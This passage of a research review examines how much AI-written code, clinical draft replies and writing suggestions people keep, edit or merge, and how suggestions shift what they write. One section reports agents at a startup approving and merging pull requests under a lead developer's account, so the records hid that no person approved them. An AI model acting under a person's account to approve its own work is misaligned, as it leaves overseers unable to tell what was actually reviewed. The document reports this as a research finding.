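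Liang and colleagues' filtering also limits how far their findings generalise. Of the 4,110 developers who had accepted completions, they kept 28%. They included only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and they searched for files that were likely to contain edits, so completions that nobody later edited may be under-represented.

They also dropped snapshots that no longer resembled the original completion, unless it had been deleted entirely. If a developer gradually rewrote a completion until nothing recognisable was left, the recorded history could stop while the code still looked like the AI's, making the completion seem to have survived better than it did. The filter therefore probably makes the split between intact and deleted code look sharper than it is.

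### How much agent-written code developers keep

Coding agents write changes directly into files, so a change is already in place when the developer decides whether to keep it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes agents that work under a developer's supervision from agents that work alone. An agent that works alone usually returns a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone has to merge into the project.

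Inertia helps a supervised agent's edits stay in the code, but the other agent submits its code as a pull request, which stays out of the project if everyone ignores it, unless the team has set up automatic merging.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on supervised agents. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the September 2026 version, 59.4% of agent-written lines survived into a commit (a saved set of changes). Developers deleted about 30% of the lines before committing, and either the agent or the developer overwrote the rest. Excluding the lines that agents themselves replaced, the survival rate was 65.4%.

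Of 100 deletions checked by hand, 92 removed code that did not reappear in the commit in any form, so developers who work with agents do not keep everything by default.

Retention was only 44.3% in the version of the data released in April 2026. Better agents may explain part of the rise, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707 and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. A different group of developers, using a different mix of tools, could have had higher retention all along.

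Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. These rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when developer and agent both contributed. The researchers note that the higher rate could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because a session in which the developer rewrites much of the agent's code no longer counts as vibe coding.

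There is some evidence that developers scrutinize vibe-coded work less. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 in code that people wrote themselves. Developers also kept more of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions. But people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the comparison doesn't prove that they were less careful.

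Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was similar in vibe coding and other sessions. Vibe coders may check what the program does without reading the code, for example by reporting that a button doesn't work. That would explain how vibe coding can lead to more security problems even though users complain often.

Users also seem to interrupt when the software gives them an obvious moment to do so. An agent's move from planning to making changes accounted for 0.1% of its recorded actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. This is suggestive evidence that presentation affects whether users intervene, since a pause before the edits may prompt a decision that a finished change would not. Users may also interrupt there because plans are easier to judge than code.

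Another reason the retention figure is probably too high is that sessions in which the developer abandons everything the agent wrote produce no commit and so never enter the dataset. If such sessions contained a fifth of all agent-written lines, true retention would be 0.8 × 59.4%, or about 48%. Baumann and colleagues could also match lines to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7% of sessions, and 16% of all sessions came from the project of the company that makes the logging tool.

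### Agent code that projects merge unchanged

Projects merge pull requests from AI agents nearly as often as those from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that, among closed pull requests, projects merged 76.8% of 31,268 from agents and 82.8% of 6,135 from people.

Researchers have used several methods to measure how often these changes are accepted without modification. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) checked whether developers modified the agent's work before accepting it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked for commits by a reviewer or visible feedback to the agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined who wrote each commit.

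| Study | Merged agent pull requests | What counts as untouched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* | 6,819 | No developer modified the submission | 76% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 364, checked by hand | No visible feedback or reviewer commits | 79% |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | 3,940, without OpenAI's Codex | Agents wrote every commit | 54% |

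(The 76% pools the two groups of developers in the study. The paper's own average of 74.1% gives them equal weight.)

The denominator matters here too, because all three studies leave out the requests that projects rejected. If about 77% of closed requests are merged and 76% of those are unmodified, only about 58% of closed requests are merged as the agent submitted them. This figure is rough because it combines two samples.

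Core developers, who do most of the work on a project, modified 28.3% of the pull requests they accepted from AI agents, compared with 23.5% for peripheral developers. Core developers may notice more problems because they know the code better, or they may give agents harder tasks.

The choice of agent makes a far larger difference. In the sample that researchers checked by hand, 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot showed human involvement, compared with 1 of 167 from Codex. Demirer and colleagues explain that Copilot's agent takes its tasks from GitHub and works on a draft pull request there, while developers give Codex its tasks through a separate interface. Much of the discussion with Codex may therefore take place before a pull request exists, so the low count does not show that Codex's code was almost always perfect or that its users almost never looked at it. Without Codex, the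 share of merged requests with visible human involvement rises from 15% to 28%.

A merge doesn't show that a person reviewed the code, either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71% of agent pull requests, slightly more than for human ones in the same projects. But in 58% of the reviewed cases, only AI agents had reviewed the code. People therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of all agent pull requests, though they may have read others without leaving a comment.

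*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) appears to contradict this. Among 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, 63.6% of the agents' requests received external review, compared with 82.7% of the human ones. Both results could be true if AI reviewers make up for some of the missing human attention. The groups also differ, since these figures cover outside contributors, who can't merge their own changes.

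An approval recorded under a person's account may have come from an AI agent. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at a financial technology startup. The researchers could check 86 approvals from the lead developer's account, and an agent session had submitted all of them. Agents also issued 262 of 317 merges under that account and set up automatic merging for another 24. The platform recorded only which account had approved the code. The study covers one small company, but other platforms' records could have the same problem.

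Code editors also let developers approve an agent's actions automatically as it works. Pull-request records don't show who has switched this on, so we can't use them to work out how common it is. The startup's figures instead measure how often an agent used a person's account at the last step.

### After the merge

*Will It Survive?* (2026) tested whether agents' code has to be fixed soon after it is merged, as one might expect if people weren't checking it. The study covered 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. When the researchers gave each pull request equal weight and compared code within the same project, agents' lines were changed at a rate about 17% lower than human lines.

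The agents' advantage is smaller and less certain than it sounds. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that within 14 days of the merge, people or agents had changed 9.6% of human lines, 8.3% of lines from agents working under human supervision and 12.0% of lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. The comparison also depends on which folders are counted. About a third of the human lines, but under 4% of the agents' lines, were in folders for third-party or automatically generated code. Including those folders raised the share of human lines that had changed from 30.1% to 50.3%, which would have made the agents look much better.

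Survival also depends on which file the code is in. *Will It Survive?* found that a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether agents' code would be changed than the content of the code was. Bad code can last for years in a file that nobody needs to open.

Code that survives may still not reach users. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that adopting supervised agents raised lines written by 741% but software releases by only 20%. They attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing. If reviewing time grows more slowly than the amount of code, reviewers spend less time on each line. Retention could then rise even if the code is no better.

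### What logs cannot show

Logs don't record whether anyone read the AI's text. Inattention lowers the acceptance rate for ghost text, because unread suggestions count as rejected, and raises retention for agents, because unread text counts as kept. If developers never look at a share u of the text and keep a share q of the rest, the acceptance rate for ghost text is (1 − u)q and retention for an agent is u + (1 − u)q.

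The table starts with an acceptance rate of 30% for ghost text, close to the early Copilot figure, and a retention rate of 60% for agents, close to the *SWE-chat* result. It derives q from these rates, where q is the share of text that developers keep when they actually judge it.

| Share never read (u) | Ghost text: q if acceptance is 30% | Agent: q if retention is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
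| 25% | 40% | 47% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |

If developers read everything, they approve of the agent's code twice as often as the completions. If they ignore half of each, they approve of the agent's code only a third as often. This model is too simple, since some people also press Tab without reading, but it shows why the gap between 30% and 60% doesn't measure a difference in quality. The two figures also come from different models, tasks and years, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of presentation either.

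A compiler or a failing test can expose bad code that nobody has read, so retention of a suggestion is better evidence of its quality in programming than in prose, where a wrong sentence produces no error message. Tests don't catch everything, as the security problems in vibe-coded commits suggest.

Logs also don't capture anchoring, the influence of a suggestion on what the programmer writes next. If a programmer dismisses a completion, the log counts a rejection even if they then type almost the same code with different variable names.

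## Usage logs from clinical inboxes: how often drafted replies are used and edited

Hospital records store both the AI draft and the message the clinician sent, even if the clinician started from a blank page. This makes them better evidence of a rejected draft's influence than programming logs are. Researchers can compare the two texts, but they can't see what the clinician would have written without a draft.

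### From the patient's message to the reply

Most published deployments use the drafting tool built into Epic, a widely used health record system, so the steps are similar. At Stanford, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt with instructions for GPT-4 to draft the reply. At UC San Diego Health, drafts took an average of 55 seconds on one day in January 2024 (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*). If the draft wasn't ready within four minutes, the physician saw the message without one.

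Stanford did not generate drafts for messages that were in languages other than English, had attachments or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf. These exclusions and technical failures left 25% of replies without a draft.

The clinician then chooses between the draft, a blank reply and, in some hospitals, the ordinary reply screen. The software inserts the draft only if the clinician chooses it, and choosing either the draft or a blank reply takes one click.

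When physicians in San Diego and Colorado used a draft, the software added a notice to patients that it had generated part of the message. A physician who dislikes that notice has a reason to write the reply from scratch even when the draft is good.

### Use rates at different hospitals

The 20% utilization rate that Garcia and colleagues found at Stanford is typical of the early results. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports 12% in nine Colorado clinics. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports 11% among 30 primary care physicians at a large academic health system, and *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports 19.4% among 75 professionals in New York.

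Other deployments had higher rates. A pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties reached 38%, and clinicians at the Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of their replies. In Wisconsin, Afshar, Gao and colleagues tested drafts with 27 physicians and later added 17 nurses (*Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, 2024). The Wisconsin figures below come from *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

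| Deployment | Dates | Model | Staff | Use | Denominator | Editing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Jul–Aug 2023 | GPT-4 | 162 clinicians | 20% | Replies with a draft available, averaged by clinician | – | No significant change |
| UC San Diego | Summer 2023 | GPT-4 | 52 physicians, 70 controls | – | – | Replies 17.9% longer | Reading 21.8% longer, writing not significantly changed |
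| Colorado | Sep 2023–Mar 2024 | GPT-4 | 166 users | 12% | Drafts generated | – | – |
| *Poetic or Prosaic?* | Sep 2023–Aug 2024 | GPT | 30 physicians | 11% | Drafts shown | Used drafts scored 0.60 for overlap (ROUGE-L) | – |
| New York | Oct 2023–Aug 2024 | Built-in AI tool | 75 professionals | 19.4% | Cases where a draft was shown | – | Median 331 seconds with draft, 355 without |
| 13 specialties | Aug 2023–Jul 2024 | GPT-4 | 323 clinicians and support staff | 38% | Generated drafts, mean rate | – | 13 seconds faster on average |
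| Wisconsin | Published 2024 | GPT-4 | 27 physicians, then 44 staff | 17.5% overall, 35.8% at follow-up | Drafts | 2.6% of drafts used with little or no editing | – |
| Dutch hospital | Mar–Jun 2024 | GPT-4 | 100 clinicians | 58% | Replies | 25% of replies passed the study's overlap cut-off | No significant difference |

Some of the spread from 11% to 58% comes from who took part. The Dutch hospital gave clinicians access only after they completed an online course, so its users had already shown some interest. Stanford emailed clinicians and let them opt out. The button layouts were probably too similar across these hospitals to explain the range.

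The Dutch clinicians also answered few messages. They sent 919 replies in 16 weeks, about nine each, while the Stanford clinicians averaged 79 each in five weeks. Clinicians who see a draft only every week or two may keep clicking on drafts out of curiosity long after busier clinicians have stopped.

Use varied just as much within the Dutch hospital, where Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%. Both groups had the same screen and the same prompts, so the difference must come from the messages, from how well the generic prompts suited them, or from the clinicians. Specialties averaged about seven clinicians each, so a few enthusiasts could account for a high rate.

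At Stanford, primary care pharmacists used drafts at an average rate of 44%, compared with 15% for physicians and advanced practitioners in the same division. Ten gastroenterology nurses, 6% of the participants, accounted for about a third of all drafts used because they answered so many messages. The pattern by role isn't consistent across hospitals. In the 13-specialty pilot, clinicians used drafts more than scheduling staff (43% against 33%). English and colleagues suggest that the roles receive different messages, and that those sent to physicians may be more complex.

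### Messages that need no reply

In New York, 80% of the messages for which the software drafted an answer got no written reply. The patient may have written only to say thank you, or the clinic may have phoned instead.

This makes the 19.4% harder to interpret. NYU Tandon describes it as a share of the cases in which a draft was shown, but it makes more sense as a share of replies. If so, 1,000 drafts led to 200 replies, about 39 of which started from the draft, so clinicians used roughly 4% of the drafts that the software wrote. If the 19.4% also covered unanswered messages, 194 of the 200 replies would have started from a draft, which contradicts the study's conclusion that use was low.

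*Poetic or Prosaic?* reports that the software generated 66,200 drafts and showed physicians 21,073 of them. The physicians used 2,264, which is 11% of the drafts shown and 3.4% of those generated.

The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two hospitals. Clinicians in Colorado used 12% of all drafts generated, roughly three times the New York rate of about 4%. New York's reported rate of 19.4% is higher than Colorado's because it uses a different denominator.

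The number of replies sent is the better denominator for judging whether clinicians accept a draft when they need to write something, because an unused reply to a thank-you note that needs no answer isn't evidence of a bad draft. The number of drafts generated is better for judging how much of clinicians' time the system takes, because they may read a draft before deciding that no reply is needed. Counting only replies can also overstate acceptance, because it leaves out cases where a clinician reads a poor draft and decides to phone the patient instead.

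### Do better drafts raise use?

The New York hospital revised its prompts during the study, and use rose from 12% to 20%. This is the closest these logs come to measuring how draft quality affects use, because the drafts changed while clinicians' options for replying stayed the same. However, growing familiarity with the tool or a different mix of messages could also have produced the rise.

In Wisconsin, revised prompts reduced the number of "thumbs down" ratings but didn't change how often physicians used the drafts. Use doubled only at the follow-up, after the nurses joined, and it isn't clear how much of the increase came from them.

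In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, physicians kept more of the draft text after prompt changes but used drafts less over the year. The two trends may be connected, because if physicians learn to skip doubtful drafts, the ones they still use will need less editing even if the average draft is no better.

The New York staff were also more likely to use drafts that were shorter, more readable and contained more information. Physicians leaned towards concise and neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to a warm tone. These preferences suggest that clinicians respond to a draft's content as well as to the button beside it. They don't prove that shortening a draft would raise its use, because simple questions may produce short drafts and also be easier to answer.

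### How much of the draft clinicians keep

The most detailed comparison of drafts with sent messages comes from the Dutch hospital. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies, and 227 of these overlapped with the draft enough to pass the study's cut-off of 10% on BLEU-1. Those 227 replies had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.86, meaning the typical one contained about 86% of the draft's words.

The finding that clinicians keep 86% of the AI's text covers only a quarter of the 919 replies, which the researchers selected because their text overlapped with the drafts, so it does not apply to AI drafts in general. Clinicians started about 42% of all the replies from a blank page. They started another 33% from the draft but ended below the overlap cut-off, and they started the remaining 25% from the draft and ended above it.

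Studies elsewhere found more editing. In Wisconsin, physicians and nurses used 17.5% of drafts overall and 2.6% with little or no change. If both percentages are based on the same set of drafts, about 15% of the drafts they used went out almost as written. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that drafts in real-world pilots almost always needed edits.

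In one example from San Diego, the draft told a patient that it was good to hear their knee pain had improved, and that their elbow might need an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the sentence about the knee but rewrote the advice about the elbow, saying that an x-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had had a fall or impact, and asking them to come in for an examination first.

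In another case, the draft included an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a weight-loss drug. The physician instead raised concerns about the dose and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects, but left the greetings, the congratulations on a recent vaccination and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand almost unchanged. The physician kept roughly two-thirds of the draft's words despite reconsidering its most important medical suggestion.

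### Anchoring or selection

The 86% overlap could be because clinicians selected drafts that already matched what they wanted to say, or because reading the drafts anchored them and changed what they said.

Selection can't fully explain the shared wording, because two people who answer the same question independently rarely use nearly all the same words. The draft must have supplied much of the text. This matters only if the draft changed the clinician's advice as well as the wording.

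A hospital's records alone can't show whether drafts change the advice clinicians give. Suppose clinicians answer 100 messages and 25 of their replies give the same advice as the draft. They might have given that advice in all 25 cases anyway and picked the drafts they agreed with, or they might have given it in only 15, in which case the drafts changed ten answers.

The Dutch replies that clinicians started from a blank page overlapped far less with the draft, but they are a poor comparison group. Clinicians probably chose a blank page when the draft was unsuitable. They had also already seen the draft, so it could have influenced these replies too.

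A hospital could separate the two explanations by generating a draft for every message and hiding a random half. Researchers would then compare every reply in each half with its draft, including replies where clinicians rejected a visible draft. *Poetic or Prosaic?* has a baseline in which physicians couldn't see the drafts, but it compares this with messages for which physicians chose to use the draft, so selection still affects the result.

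The San Diego study gives better evidence that drafts change what physicians send. It randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and also followed 70 physicians who never got them. Access to drafts made replies 17.9% longer on average. This estimate includes replies written without using the draft, so physicians' tendency to choose good drafts can't explain the increase. In the group that waited, the median reply grew from 252 to 287 characters once the drafts arrived, while the median for physicians who never got drafts stayed at about 211.

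The 17.9% increase in average reply length in San Diego is also large for a tool that people use occasionally. At the Dutch hospital, replies that kept a substantial part of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies started from blank. If drafts lengthened replies by the same proportion in San Diego, physicians would have had to rely on them in about a third of all replies to produce that increase. That share is possible but well above the Stanford rate from the same summer. Drafts may also have lengthened replies that physicians wrote from scratch.

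Longer replies don't necessarily contain different advice. In the San Diego examples, the physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the medical content, so the extra length could be mostly courtesy. There is some evidence that AI assistance influences content. *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) found that oncologists' replies in a simulation became more consistent when they had AI assistance.

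### How much time drafts save

Clinicians at the Dutch hospital who kept a substantial part of the draft spent more time reading and less time writing than those who chose a blank page. They took a median of 53 seconds to start their reply and another 74 seconds to finish it, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians who started from the draft and then discarded most of it took longest, at 171 seconds.

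Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in time at Stanford either, although clinicians reported a lighter mental load. In the 13-specialty pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds per message, while clinicians saved only 3. The New York staff answered about 7% faster when they used a draft, but they may have used drafts mainly for simpler messages, which would make the drafts look more helpful than they were.

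The San Diego study avoids that problem because it was randomized. Tai-Seale and colleagues estimated that access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8%, and found no significant effect on writing time. The reading estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 41%. Median reading time also rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the group still waiting for drafts, so something else may have contributed to the increase.

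Drafted replies save clinicians so little time that turning one down can be rational. In the earlier model, checking and fixing a draft took much less effort than writing a reply, but in a clinical inbox the two seem to take almost equal effort. A clinician who mostly gets short questions or types quickly may do better by ignoring all drafts.

### How far drafts are from what clinicians write

Drafts may save so little time partly because they differ from what clinicians want to say. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference at Dartmouth by comparing AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written without them. No clinician edited a draft in the study, so its figures are estimates of how much editing the drafts would need.

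The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained 300 real messages and the replies clinicians had sent at the time. The second contained 300 real messages that four nurses answered for the study, with plenty of time and a list of themes to cover. The third contained 100 partly synthetic messages, which clinicians also answered for the study.

A language model trained for the task looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. If the draft had matching content, the clinician could keep it. If not, the clinician would have to add the sentence. Anything left over in the draft would have to go. With M matches, A additions and D deletions, the score is:

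2M ÷ (2M + A + D)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two match. The clinician would need to delete eight sentences and add three, so the score is 4 ÷ 15, or about 0.27. The best score in the study was similar, at 0.26, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the partly synthetic messages.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret that score as a 26% reduction in editing, compared with deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply. But a clinician who starts from a blank page has nothing to delete. In the example, a clinician who ignores the draft writes five sentences, while one who uses it reads ten, deletes eight and writes three. The draft saves time only if reading and deleting takes less time than writing two sentences.

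The researchers also tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another, using three replies to each of 40 messages. The average score was 0.24, slightly below the best AI model's. Much of the gap between drafts and replies therefore reflects differences between clinicians and would remain even if the AI wrote as well as a good colleague. Clinicians may not find a draft useful unless it matches their own habits.

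Drafts and replies were more alike in their general themes, where the same Gemini model scored 0.64. The clearest difference was that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompts or training did so in 2% of drafts. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that the medicine might require a change in diet, whereas a physician asked if she could be pregnant. A busy clinician who only edited the draft could miss such an omission.

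The Dartmouth researchers also warn that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. That is plausible, but they didn't time anyone in this study and plan to measure editing time in future work. Their hospital does not use the models for live messages.

The scores may overstate how much clinicians would edit, because someone who sees an acceptable draft may leave it alone even if they would have written something else. The Dartmouth comparison can't capture this effect, since its clinicians wrote without seeing the AI's text. The Dutch clinicians saw the drafts and could choose which ones to use, so anchoring and selection could both have raised their overlap. The difference between 86% and 26% doesn't measure those effects, because the first figure counts shared words in selected replies and the second scores matching content across all replies.

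### Newer models

The deployments in the table took place in the GPT-4 era, and drafts have improved since. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rated drafts for 51 messages, mostly from early 2026, without knowing which system had written them. They judged that about 70% of drafts from systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed no editing, compared with 28% of those from Epic's built-in tool.

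The newer models may not fully explain the better results. The Mayo systems could also retrieve more of the patient's record, including data from a separate radiation oncology database, and their prompts had fewer restrictions. Reviewers complained that Epic's drafts were often reassuring but didn't answer the question. The researchers also chose messages that required clinical judgement, for which access to the record matters more than for simple administrative requests.

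Highly rated drafts can still contain errors. All three systems recommended that one patient repeat a prostate cancer blood test every six months, which was inappropriate in that case. A Gemini draft wrongly told another patient to fast before the same type of test. Cao and colleagues point out that clinicians may have to verify a draft even when its wording needs no changes, so less editing won't necessarily mean less work.

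Clinicians' ratings of drafts are also a poor guide to how often staff use them. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) found that 16 primary care physicians in New York considered AI drafts comparable in quality to replies from health professionals. But staff in the New York deployment started from the draft only about a fifth of the time. Part of the gap may arise because judging a reply good is different from deciding to send it under one's own name. It may also arise because, as the Dartmouth result suggests, even a good reply from a colleague is seldom what a particular clinician would have written.

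If better drafts now need less editing, clinicians will probably use them more often, and the rates from 2023 and 2024 will understate use of current systems. The size of the increase will depend partly on whether clinicians notice the improvement, and those who stopped reading drafts after a few bad ones may not.

### Whether availability is enough

In most of these deployments, clinicians could use a draft with one click but usually wrote their own reply. The Dutch oncologists turned down four out of five drafts, although they had the same buttons as the neurologists. These results are strong evidence that people don't accept AI text just because it is available.

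These deployments didn't compare different ways of presenting the draft, so their low use rates are compatible with either a large or a small presentation effect. Much more of the draft might reach patients if a hospital put it directly into the reply box, and use might fall close to zero if the hospital hid it in a menu.

Even when clinicians rarely use the drafts, the drafts could also influence the replies they write themselves. The Dutch clinicians who chose a blank page took a median of 34 seconds to do so. The drafts they turned down had a median of 49 words, which takes about 12 seconds to read, so many of them had time to read the draft before writing their own reply.

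## Experiments on what people write when text is suggested

In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who sees suggestions and then compare the finished texts, which hospital records alone don't allow. In most of these experiments, suggestions changed both what people wrote and how fast they wrote it. But much of the evidence comes from paid participants using models that are now obsolete.

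### Words and phrases on a phone keyboard

The first experiments predate today's large language models. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, asked 38 people to review four restaurants they had visited, two above average and two below. Their phone keyboard showed three words at a time, and people could tap repeatedly to insert a whole phrase. The software favoured positive phrases for half of the reviews and negative phrases for the other half. The researchers called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't take them as hints about what to write.

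Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones. This difference was about 77% of the effect of one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content did not change measurably, but even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average.

The keyboard looked the same whether it suggested positive or negative phrases, so the difference between the reviews must come from the wording of the suggestions. But every review was written with suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the positive phrases made reviews more positive or the negative ones made them more negative.

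Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, added the missing comparison with writing done without suggestions. They had 109 people caption 12 photographs: four without suggestions, four with three suggested words always visible, and four with suggestions only when the model was fairly confident. They counted a word as predictable if the model would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, so they could apply the same measure to captions written without suggestions.

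Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 with constant suggestions. The unaided captions had about 1.1 more unpredictable words (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6). The effect is small, but it can mean losing a detail from a 14-word caption. In an exploratory analysis, people used fewer adjectives, especially colour words, when they had suggestions.

Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. People may accept a suggested word in place of a more specific one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". They may also skip a word, as when someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" on the keyboard, taps it and leaves out "green". Of the captions that people wrote without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next one.

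Saving effort can't fully explain the result. People trying to minimize taps should have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter, but those captions were the longest. Hiding the less confident suggestions didn't restore the lost detail. Captions written that way still had about 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than those written without suggestions.

### Indian and American writers

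Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested longer suggestions from a newer model, GPT-4o. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write at least 50 words each about their favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. A random 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans got ghost-text suggestions of up to ten words. The others wrote unaided.

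On average, Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a task and Americans 19%. The overall rate across all 12,015 suggestions was lower, at 12.3%, because tasks with many suggestions tended to have lower acceptance rates. The software offered new text whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second, and 69% of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second as people kept typing. Despite the low acceptance rates, the AI supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

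The researchers used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the essays were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. A statistical model correctly predicted the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the emails, which mention few foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it.

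The researchers compared assisted writers from each country with unaided writers from the other to find the direction of the drift. AI moved Indian essays towards the unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays towards the unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The drift towards American style was stronger, but both groups may also have been moving towards the model's own generic style.

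For example, one person writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and setting off firecrackers over four days, while another writing with them mentioned "joyous celebrations", gifts and warmth. An essay on biryani written without suggestions described the Malabar style, with nutmeg and a side of raita, while one written with them praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

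The evidence that AI changed which foods people chose is weaker. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians who had AI assistance chose sushi, and none of the 24 without it did. But if three of these 60 people liked sushi best regardless of the AI, all three would be in the assisted group about one time in five by chance.

Some of the paper's statistics are also less certain than they look. Agarwal and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of essays as if the pairs were independent, although only 118 people wrote them. They also report that Indians modified suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans (63.5% against 59.4%), but to test this they counted 100 random resamples of the same data as separate observations. With only about 260 assisted tasks, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

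Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI makes texts more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) summarises two earlier ones that found it does. Padmakumar and He reported less diverse argumentative essays when people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions, and Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no such effect in student essays, although access to AI improved their quality.

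Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared ghost text from GPT-4o with a version in which the AI only asked questions. Their 401 participants wrote either reflections on things they were grateful for or a letter of thanks. Those with ghost text accepted 18% of suggestions in the reflections and 12% in the letters. The two kinds of help made no measurable difference to how much people disclosed about themselves.

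That result is weak evidence that suggestions do not change personal writing. The study had no unaided group, and a language model scored disclosure from 1 to 3. Both groups averaged 2.92 for personal information, which left almost no room for one to score higher than the other. A letter could also become more generic and still disclose just as much.

### Whole drafts

A full draft supplies the structure and main points as well as the wording. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 120 people acted as staff in a legislator's office and answered three letters from constituents. One group wrote unaided, a second could type "@" to choose from five suggested sentences, and a third could click a button to put a complete draft into the editor. The suggestions came from GPT-3,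 which predates ChatGPT. Another 1,000 people later rated how helpful the replies were.

| Group (40 people each) | Minutes for three replies | Words per reply | Share of text from AI | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 16.4 | 115.8 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Sentences | 15.8 | 90.5 | 51% | 0.60 |
| Full draft | 8.5 | 88.0 | 76% | 0.69 |

The full drafts averaged only 74 words, and Fu and colleagues suggest that people anchored on that length. This is plausible, but people who chose individual sentences never saw a complete draft, and their replies were almost as short. Fu and colleagues suggest that these people put their effort into choosing suggestions instead of writing more.

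Presentation doesn't explain the whole gap between 51% and 76%, because the full drafts were probably better as well as longer. The model's input was the constituent's whole letter when it drafted a reply, but only a highlighted sentence or the last few words of the reply when it suggested a sentence. The length limit could also cut off a suggested sentence.

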